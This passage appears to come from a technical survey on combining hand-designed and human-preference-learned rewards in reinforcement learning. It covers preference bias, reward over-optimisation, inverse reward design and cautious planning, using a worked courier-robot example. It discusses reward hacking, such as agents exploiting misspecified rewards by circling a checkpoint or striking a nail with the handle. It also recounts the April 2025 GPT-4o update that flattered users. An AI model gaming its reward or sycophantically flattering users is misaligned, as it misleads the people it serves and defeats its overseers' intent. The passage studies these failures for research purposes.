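A separate theorem covers the version without this extra exploration. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, people have already compared its trajectories with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward matches their choices. The policy is also the best one under the repaired reward, so the reference's trajectories cannot rank above the policy's under that reward. People therefore do not rank them higher either, and the policy is at least as good as the reference. The courier that stays on the lawn because its reference does so is exactly as good as the reference, so it meets this guarantee.

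The proof assumes error-free judgements of how far each trajectory falls short of the best behaviour, comparisons of every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and an agent that finds the best policy exactly. In the experiments, the labels were noisy and reflected total reward rather than this shortfall, and training might not have found the best policy, so the theorem explains why the method should work but does not guarantee the reported results.

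### Explanations and automatic labels

A comparison of two whole trips does not show which step made one of them worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this causes some of the variation in their results. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) proposes ITERS, a method in which a user judges a trajectory and explains what was good or bad about it. For the courier, a user might mark the loop as bad and point to the repeated checkpoint. ITERS then makes more training examples by randomising features that are unimportant to the explanation. On three tasks, feedback on a handful of trajectories was enough to correct the reward, but that feedback was simulated. The method also accepts only a few kinds of explanation and works only on tasks that divide into separate episodes.

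Comparisons can also help to choose the designed reward before anyone adds a learned part. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to write reward functions for robot tasks, with four candidates in each of five rounds. Earlier systems trained a policy on each candidate and kept the one whose policy completed the task best. When a robot has to hammer in a nail, this rule favours a reward that depends mostly on the nail's position, and the robot may learn to strike with the handle. *CoRe* instead keeps the candidate that agrees with the largest share of preference labels, which is also quicker because it doesn't require training a policy for each candidate. But this method can detect errors only in behaviour that appears in the labelled clips.

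In CoRe, the learned reward is a network that scores camera images. Ni and colleagues call it a residual reward, but according to their equations, they fit it to the preferences without including the code reward. They then limit each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 and add the two. This makes CoRe closer to an equally weighted sum than to a correction, so it could count the same feature twice.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, on four of the seven tasks with rigid objects, and a calculated average for all seven.

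| Task | Code reward alone | Learned reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object into a hole | 93.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Press a button | 59.3 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
| Hammer a nail | 54.0 | 49.3 | 98.0 |
| Insert a peg | 88.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of seven tasks | 83.4 | 59.0 | 99.0 |

The code reward did better than the learned reward on most of these tasks, but worse on three others involving cloth, rope and water. Combining the two also gave the best results on those three. Using stronger AI models with either reward alone did not give the same improvement. On the hammer task, writing the code reward with GPT-5.4 raised its success rate from 54.0 to only 54.7 per cent, and using a newer model to label the data for the learned reward raised its success rate from 49.3 to 62.6 per cent. On a physical arm, the policy trained with CoRe hammered in the nail in 80 per cent of twenty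 attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the next best method.

Eureka, a system that selects reward code by task completion, averaged 75.5 per cent on the seven tasks, compared with 83.4 per cent for the code selected by preferences. This suggests that selecting by preferences helps, though the two systems also use different prompts and update their rewards at different times.

The preferences came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can interpret images, rather than from people. Gemini compared frames from pairs of clips. Judged by which clip came closer to completing the task, it chose correctly in 51.5 per cent of pairs, chose wrongly in 15.0 per cent and gave no preference in 33.5 per cent. Ni and colleagues left the pairs without a preference out when training the learned reward, so about 23 per cent of the labels they used were wrong. A lower error rate, 15 per cent, more than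 halved the success of Cao and colleagues' hand-written formula with a correction. CoRe may have been harmed less because Gemini's mistakes fell mainly on close pairs, whereas Cao and colleagues' program flipped easy and hard labels alike.

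## When the learned reward is wrong as well

Random labelling mistakes are the easiest to overcome. If raters pick the worse clip 15 per cent of the time for every pair, they still pick the better one most of the time, so enough comparisons will reveal the right order. But extra labels do not help if the raters share a bias, if the designer misinterprets their choices, or if nobody has compared the behaviour the agent ends up with.

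### Length and agreement

People who compare chatbot answers are influenced by presentation as well as content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website that collects such comparisons, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis, even when the information is similarly good. Many of these effects reflect ordinary human judgement rather than carelessness, so they are hard to remove while collecting the data.

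The preference for length can be small in the raw data, but training can amplify it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence on amplification, including a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human preferences dramatically increases a slight skew towards length.

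A slight human preference for longer answers can become a large error in the learned reward. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward that is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. Suppose the longer answer has 100 extra words, and the fitted reward keeps rising at the same rate. An answer with 1,000 extra words then gains about 2 points, as much as an improvement in quality that would win 88 per cent of comparisons. Adding the words may be easier for a language model to learn than making that improvement.

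Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which rewards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this bias assuming unlimited data and an ideally flexible reward model. Even then, the learned reward favours agreement if raters do.

Removing a bias can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two remedies for length bias. One balances the training data by length, and the other trains a separate part of the reward model to absorb the effect of length. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. A hand-written length penalty could fail on the same prompts.

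*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more precise target. A reward model may consider length in some cases, but it should not prefer a wrong answer to a right one just because the wrong one is wordier. The paper uses maths problems whose correct solutions can be either brief or nearly 500 words long.

### Summed reward and regret

Even careful judgements can produce a wrong reward if the designer assumes the wrong model of how people choose. The usual formula assumes that people compare the total reward collected within each clip. In their 2022 work on preference models, Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

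$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[r(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

Here $r(\sigma)$ is the reward collected in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from situation $s$. The logistic formula stays the same, but the difference in regret replaces the difference in summed reward.

In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, a van loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick. Suppose the van's best route crosses two brick squares and then six ordinary ones. One clip shows it taking the two brick steps, and another shows it driving two steps the wrong way on ordinary road. The table leaves out the reward for arriving, which would add the same amount to every best return.

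| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from start | Best return from end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal, on brick | −4 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, on ordinary road | −2 | −10 | −12 | 4 |

People choose the van driving the wrong way 88 per cent of the time if they judge by summed reward, but only 2 per cent of the time if they judge by regret.

A designer who assumes the wrong one of these rules will misread the choices. Suppose people judge by regret, but the designer fits a summed reward that depends only on the road surface. To explain a 98 per cent preference, the learned reward must score two brick steps 4 points higher than two ordinary ones. That makes each brick step 2 points better than an ordinary one, when it is really 1 point worse. A van trained on this reward would seek out brick, although the raters judged every clip correctly.

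Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. Participants learned the task's rewards as sums of money and drove the van themselves before comparing clips. The regret model predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. But neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57 per cent, and the summed-reward model gave them roughly 54 per cent.

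With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model, but with 181 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which without them produced policies worse than random driving.

The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do when they know little about the task. It also requires estimating the best return under every candidate reward, which takes more computation than adding up rewards. The two models make the same predictions for complete trips that start in the same place and have predictable results, so the choice between them would not affect comparisons of the courier's whole routes. The choice does matter for the short clips that robotics researchers often use.

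### Rewards that fail under further training

A learned reward can look accurate because the agent that trained alongside it behaves well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah practised for either 1 million or 8 million steps, while a program supplied the same number of comparisons in both cases, based on the true reward. The runner that practised longer performed better, but new agents trained on its reward performed worse than those trained on the other runner's reward.

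McKinney and colleagues suggest this happened because the runner, with more practice, produced mostly successful clips for comparison, so the reward model was trained on little of the stumbling that a new agent starts with. They did not find the same effect of practice in small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

Researchers have more recently measured how far developers can optimise a learned reward before performance suffers. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as a language model's KL divergence from its starting policy increases, the true reward first rises with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak in true reward depends on the number of comparisons. In place of people, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000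 pairs of answers. Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned rewards from these labels. The researchers then sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward and scored it with the large model.

The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so those results barely distinguish the two.

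Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the improvement in true reward over the starting policy:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37 per cent. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimisation, which may instead exploit errors in the learned reward.

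These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without using reinforcement learning, and they treated the large model's scores as the truth. If human raters overvalue length, training on more of their labels will make the learned reward reproduce that preference more accurately. A more capable automatic judge may not solve the problem either, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that better reasoning does not necessarily make an evaluator more robust to over-optimisation.

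### How errors combine

Averaging a designed reward with a learned one can reduce error, but only if the two are wrong in different ways. Express both in the same units and write each as the true objective $r$ plus an error:

$$\hat r_D = r + e_D, \qquad \hat r_L = r + e_L$$

If the learned reward has a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the average is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\hat r_D + \alpha\hat r_L = r + (1-\alpha)e_D + \alpha e_L$$

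The true objective keeps its full weight while each error shrinks. Let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_L$ be the standard deviations of the errors across behaviours, and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the combined error is then

$$\sigma_R^2 = (1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_L^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\rho\,\sigma_D\sigma_L$$

Averaging the designed and learned rewards with equal weights reduces the standard deviation of the error to 71 per cent of its original value if the two errors are equal in size and independent ($\rho = 0$). With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 87 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 it does not fall at all. Equal weights can increase the error when one reward is much less accurate than the other. If the learned reward's error is independent but twice as large as the designed reward's, the equal average has 12 per cent more error than the designed reward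 alone. Giving the learned reward a fifth of the weight would make the error 11 per cent smaller than the designed reward's.

McKinney and colleagues found that averaging reward networks helped in a simulated building with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The networks had little training data from the outer room and sometimes gave places there very high values. When new agents trained on a single network's reward, some did much worse than the original agent. When they trained on the average of five networks, all of them did at least as well as the original. The networks' predictions for the outer room differed, so averaging reduced the falsely high values. But it would not have removed a bias that all five had learned from the same raters.

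An agent also looks for the behaviour that a reward overrates most, so a small average error is not enough. In the courier example, the loop should score 10 points below the pavement. The designed reward puts it 6 points above, an error of 16, and the learned reward puts it only 3 below, an error of 7. The average overrates the loop by

$$16(1-\alpha) + 7\alpha$$

which is less than 10 only if the learned reward has more than two-thirds of the weight. This is the same limit as the weight of 2 in the plain sum. Because both rewards err in the loop's favour, no average can reduce the error below 7.

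Showing raters the designed score can create a shared error of this kind. Suppose each rater's judgement is $k$ times the displayed score plus $1-k$ times the true value. The learned reward then has the error $k\,e_D$. If the raters ignore the score ($k=0$), the learned reward needs 37.5 per cent of the weight to put the pavement above the loop. If $k$ is one half, it needs 75 per cent. If $k$ is above 0.625, the learned reward also ranks the loop above the pavement, so no weight can correct the order. A fitted correction would also fail above this value, because it removes only the fraction $1-k$ of the designer's error.

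Checking whether raters agree would not expose the problem, since they all see the same score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so quality checks based on agreement miss the bias. Raters may still resist a displayed score, as most of the volunteers in Cao and colleagues' window-opening trial seem to have done. But that trial had only five people judging one task, which is too little evidence to show how large $k$ usually is.

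The two rewards can also come to share an error when all the comparisons come from behaviour that the designed reward scores highly. A courier trained on the designed reward circles the checkpoint, so every recording shows a loop. People may prefer smooth loops to jerky ones, and the fitted function may then reward staying near the checkpoint. Both rewards would then overrate the loop even though every label was correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reward repair guards against this by including trips from a reference policy.

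### Using another signal when human data are biased

People may also misunderstand the situation they are judging. In 2022, Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, proposed balancing a designed reward against people's expectations of the agent. Raters see two clips and say which one they would expect, not which is better. A network learns a surrogate reward $u$ from their answers, and the agent trains on

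$$r_{\text{designed}}(s,a) + \lambda\big(u(s,a) + H_{\text{env}} + H_\pi\big)$$

The bracket measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches what people expect. The surrogate captures both the actions people expect and their beliefs about what those actions will do, so nobody has to estimate the two separately. $H_{\text{env}}$ is the unpredictability of the environment, and $H_\pi$ is that of the policy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much expectations count.

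Gong and Zhang tested this on simulated robots and raters. The raters believed the robot would slip on ice and cross sand easily, but it handled ice well, and sand trapped it in one task and only slowed it down in another. The table shows the average designed return.

| Task | Designed reward only | Human data only | Two policies multiplied | Designed reward plus expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
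| Sand traps the robot | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 | 96.8 |
| Sand slows the robot | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 | 92.4 |

The combined method chose the ice when the sand was a trap, and chose the sandy route the raters expected when that route was only slightly worse. Multiplying the probabilities from two separately trained policies failed when the policies conflicted. But Gong and Zhang tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each task, and larger values made the robot behave more as the raters mistakenly expected.

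They also asked people about a self-driving car on a sleety road, where the car in front suddenly slows down. Twelve of the 14 valid participants expected braking to work well, but the road was too slippery for it. An agent trained only on their comparisons braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the other car. An agent trained only on the designed reward changed lanes immediately. The combined agent braked first and then changed lanes.

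| Training | Average rating out of 10 | Designed return |
|---|---|---|
| Designed reward only | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Human data only | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Both | 7.6 | 11.0 |

Eleven new participants gave the ratings. They may have had the same mistaken belief about braking, so a high rating does not show that the behaviour was safe. The method also relies on the designed reward to cover what people misunderstand. If that reward contained an error like the checkpoint loop, the agent would need good human data to correct it.

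Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, use the agent's own policy instead of a designed reward as the additional signal. Each time the reward model learns from new comparisons, it maximises

$$\text{fit to the comparisons} - \lambda V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the return that the learned reward gives to the agent's current policy. This lowers the reward for whatever the agent is doing unless the comparisons support it. For example, if the courier drives into the pond because the learned reward overrates it, the extra term pushes the pond's value down. Nobody has compared the pond with anything, so no label pushes it back up.

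However, the paper's explanation contradicts this formula. According to the explanation, the term favours rewards under which the current policy scores well, which would make the pond more attractive. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method earned higher true returns in simulated walking and running tasks than PEBBLE, with or without extra data augmentation. They ran each method three times, using artificial raters whose choices were sometimes mistaken or short-sighted. Even with the sign in the formula, the method has no evidence about quality beyond the raters' comparisons. If raters consistently overvalue long answers, their comparisons will keep supporting the reward for length.

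### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same difficulty can arise when a developer adds a new feedback signal to rewards that already work. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than a hand-written rule. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, taken together, had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

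This could happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the primary reward has 90 per cent of the weight and user ratings have 10 per cent, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points. If the weights are 70 and 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

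OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or say how it produced the primary reward. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, might have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier post, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

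Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small group of users. These trials also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the flattery that the new signal rewarded could easily improve the trial results too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because the trial users seemed to like it.

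## Treating both rewards as evidence about the objective

A weighted sum, a gate and a fitted correction each give the agent a single reward to maximize, and the agent cannot tell if that reward is wrong for some behaviour. A method that treats both rewards as evidence instead tracks the objectives that could explain both the designed reward and the comparisons, and makes the agent cautious where those objectives differ. Cao and colleagues also start from a range of possible true rewards when they argue for a correction term, but their method keeps only the most probable one.

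### What a designed reward reveals

Designers test a reward in a training environment before they use it elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour with a higher true return in that environment. The designed reward is then evidence about which behaviour is good in training, but only weak evidence about anything else.

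Suppose the courier's designer tested the robot in a small park with a pavement and a pond but no lawn, on a one-way path that made circling impossible. The designed reward sent the robot along the pavement, as people wanted. Adding a penalty for ruined grass would not have changed the robot's trips, so the missing penalty is no evidence that people don't care about grass. When the robot moves to the larger park, it should treat the values of the lawn and the loop as unknown.

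Write $\hat r$ for the designed reward, $r$ for a candidate true objective, and $J_r(\pi_{\hat r})$ for the return under $r$ of the policy that $\hat r$ produces in training. The assumption becomes

$$P(\hat r \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta J_r(\pi_{\hat r})\big)}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_{r'} \exp\big(\beta J_r(\pi_{r'})\big)$$

where the sum runs over every reward $r'$ the designer could have written, and a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior probability of $r$, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the designed reward.

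The normalising term $Z(r)$ is essential. Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot along the pavement and one that sends it into the pond, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the likelihood of the pavement reward under three candidate objectives.

| Candidate objective | Pavement | Pond | Without $Z$ | With $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pond is a disaster | 10 | −10 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
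| The pond is just as good | 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| Every trip is worth a lot | 100 | 100 | 22,026 | 0.50 |

$Z$ makes each candidate's probability depend on how much better the designer's choice was than the alternatives. Without it, the third candidate would be the most probable simply because its numbers are large. If all three candidates were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 47 per cent and the others 27 per cent each.

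Calculating $Z$ takes a lot of computation because it requires finding a policy for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. In the first, they use a random sample of those rewards. In the second, they work out how the designed reward makes the robot behave in training, treat that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour.

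### The lava experiment

An agent that maximized its average reward over the posterior would ignore the uncertainty, because this is the same as maximizing one reward, the posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and choose the trajectory $\tau$ whose lowest score is highest:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \min_i r_i(\tau)$$

They also tried taking the lowest reward at each step separately. This worked better, probably because the lowest value for each type of terrain could then come from a different sampled reward.

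"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contain 5 per cent lava, which the designer forgot to account for. In the simplest version, the robot can detect lava. Because the training map has no lava, it gives no evidence about what weight lava should have in the reward. Some plausible rewards therefore penalize lava heavily, so a cautious robot goes around it.

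Another version simulates reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test one classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. Rewards based on either sensor explain the designer's choice equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a target that registers as one on both sensors.

In a harder version, the robot has no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The designer gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A linear formula, fitted to 1,000 examples of these three types, predicts the points from the measurements. The examples include no lava, so its predictions for lava are arbitrary. A robot that took the formula literally drove into lava more often than one that treated it as evidence. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known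 types, since it could easily label a lava square as the target.

These results support using the method when unfamiliar terrain is dangerous. Lava was the only new thing in the test, so a robot that avoided anything unfamiliar would also have done well.

### Asking the designer to choose

The inference can leave many candidate objectives equally likely, and further questions can separate them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 non-stop, but never sets a penalty for overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. When given a new set of flights, the program buys a cheap overnight one.

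Ordinary inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks Alice to choose between two candidate rewards that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. The question is useful because it reveals her preference between two flights that are not her first choice. A perfect designer who picks the best of five rewards can give only five different answers, but comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal any of 120 possible orderings.

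The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which favours questions that Alice can answer confidently but whose answers the program cannot predict. It can also fix most of the weights and let her set one or two, perhaps with sliders.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights and on navigation in a small grid, with 20 features in each. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better policies in new environments than full inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did substantially better still. Simple questions about linear rewards were enough to learn a true reward that also depended on products of features. But when the program wrongly modeled the true reward as linear, it ended up with high confidence and still performed badly.

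In all these tests, a program simulated the designer, using the same choice formula and the same $\beta$ that the inference assumed. The results therefore do not show how accurately people would answer. These questions also cannot reveal the value of a feature missing from the training environment, so they would not have helped with lava.

### Comparisons and designed rewards in one formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place designed rewards and comparisons in the same framework. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, and people are more likely to choose options whose behaviour earns more true reward:

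$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

For a comparison, $C$ contains the two trajectories being compared, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a designed reward, $C$ contains the rewards the designer could have written, and $\psi$ maps each one to the behaviour it produces in training, so the formula becomes the likelihood used in inverse reward design. The framework also covers demonstrations, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. If the choices are independent given the true objective, their likelihoods multiply.

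Combining evidence in this way differs from adding the rewards. The test in the small park supports objectives that rank the pavement above the pond, and people's comparisons support objectives that rank the pavement above the lawn. The product supports objectives that do both. The designed reward's 12 points for the loop no longer count, because the designer never saw the robot circle. The learned reward's 5 points for the pond don't count either, because nobody compared the pond with anything.

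Jeon and colleagues constructed an example in which a robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A designed reward with three equal weights produced the right movements in two training scenes, but so did many other weightings, and some brought the arm too close to the person in new scenes. After someone improved one of the robot's movements and answered one comparison, every remaining weighting gave the right movement in all four scenes. The example assumed a known true reward and error-free answers.

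### Options the designer never had

The formula needs a list of the options people had, and for a designed reward somebody has to guess that list. Suppose the courier's software can't detect grass, and every reward the designer could write sends the robot either across the lawn or into the pond. The designer picks one that leads across the lawn. Assuming that the choice was between the lawn and the pavement leads to the conclusion that people prefer the lawn, when they actually prefer the pavement. Assuming that all three routes were available leads to the same mistake, but also to the correct conclusion that the lawn is better than the pond.

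Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, sort such errors into five classes, according to whether the person had access to the best option and how the real and assumed choice sets overlap. They simulated 24 cases of each class in grid worlds, using demonstrations instead of designed rewards. The table gives the average true return a robot lost by assuming the wrong set.

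| Was the best option open to the person? | Assumed set compared with the real one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference. The last class had the highest average loss because it is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. This happens when the person chooses the lawn and the inference considers only the lawn and the pavement. One case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of that average.

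Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the last class less likely. *I Know What You Meant* recommends the reverse. It argues that robots that overestimate what people can demonstrate learn to copy clumsy demonstrations, and proves that underestimating the options has the better worst case. In the extreme, if the inference assumed that the lawn was the designer's only option, the choice would carry no information and could not mislead. Both studies concern demonstrations, so neither settles which assumption is better for designed rewards. Questions like those of Mindermann and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the designer the full list of options.

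### When the two sources conflict

Multiplying likelihoods is correct if the model of each source is correct. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that when one model is wrong, two confident sources can disagree so strongly that every candidate objective gets a very low likelihood from at least one of them. Rescaling such tiny numbers can produce nonsense. The likelihoods in this table are invented, and all three candidates start with equal probability.

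| What people care about | Likelihood of the designed reward | Likelihood of the comparisons | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, whatever happens to the grass | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Grass more than speed | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 16% |
| Neither, only a quiet robot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 67% |

The objective with the highest posterior probability is one that neither source supports. The result also depends heavily on the smallest likelihoods, which are the hardest to estimate. If the likelihood of the designed reward under the second objective were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, that objective's posterior probability would rise from 16 to 95 per cent.

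Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to spread belief over a wider range of objectives when the sources conflict. They assume that each source has already produced a reward, written as a weighted sum of features, and that the agent can learn more later, so it should avoid actions that would rule out a good result under any plausible reward. They want the combined distribution to have four properties:

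- **Mixed weights.** If each source gets a few weights wrong independently, the correct weight for a feature probably comes from one of the two. The distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from either source.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose that one source favours the cheapest flight and the other the shortest, and the options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5, $6 for 2 and $9 for 1. The distribution should include rewards that would choose the middle two.
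- **Informativeness.** If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately.
- **Balance.** The behaviours that the two original rewards produce should be about equally common, even if one reward uses much larger numbers.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviour instead of weights. It draws each reward in the distribution as follows:

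1. Pick a random share $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, a share $b$ from an agent trained on one reward and the rest from an agent trained on the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward whose policy has the same average features as the whole set.

A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents trained on the mixed-weight rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods. The informativeness column gives the strongest version of that property that each method satisfies.

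| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Informativeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | Medium | No |
| Bell curve around the average reward | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Random averages of the two rewards | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
| Random averages of mixed-weight rewards | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Mixed-weight rewards, all equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
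| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

No method has all the desired properties, because some of them conflict. In a simulated kitchen, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that it can then make into cake or toast. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent makes dough, since neither reward alone would lead to pasta. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, in case both 3-point weights are mistakes and people want pasta. Which is better depends on how much the designer trusts the two rewards.

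Other tests in the kitchen had clearer answers. When both rewards favoured cake, every method made one except the bell curve, which left about a 22 per cent probability that people disliked cake. When one reward favoured toast and the other gave a smaller reward for cake, the weighted sum always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were best at stopping at dough and keeping both options open, though they sometimes did nothing. These tests used five random seeds in one small environment and no human comparisons.

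MIRD also guarantees that no reward in its distribution leads to a lower true return than the worse of the two original rewards does, if the true objective is a weighted sum of the same features. This guarantee offers little help in the courier example. The two original rewards lead to the loop and the pond, so every reward that MIRD draws leads to an average true return between −10 and 0. None of them leads to the pavement, whereas a plain sum does at any weight between 2 and 8. MIRD-IF might lead there too, by pairing the designed penalty for water with learned weights that do not favour circling.

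### Worst-case planning on the four routes

We can test cautious planning by hand if we treat the courier's designed and learned rewards as the only two plausible objectives. The robot scores each route under both rewards and takes the route whose lower score is highest. The last two columns repeat the calculation after adding 10 to every learned value.

| Route | Designed reward | Learned reward | Lower score | Learned + 10 | Lower score |
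|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | 6 | 3 | **3** | 13 | 6 |
| B, lawn | 8 | −3 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| C, checkpoint loop | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| D, pond | −10 | 5 | −10 | 15 | −10 |

Caution picks the pavement at first, but after the change it picks the loop. No comparison can tell the designer which calculation to use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the same weakness and solved it with a reference point. The designer picks a reference behaviour and subtracts its score under each reward from every other score under that reward, which cancels any constant added to that reward. The choice of reference still matters, as the table of lower scores shows.

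| Reference | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | **0** | −6 | −3 | −16 | Pavement |
| B, lawn | −2 | 0 | **3** | −18 | Loop |
| C, checkpoint loop | −6 | −4 | **0** | −22 | Loop |
| D, pond | −2 | −8 | −5 | **0** | Pond |

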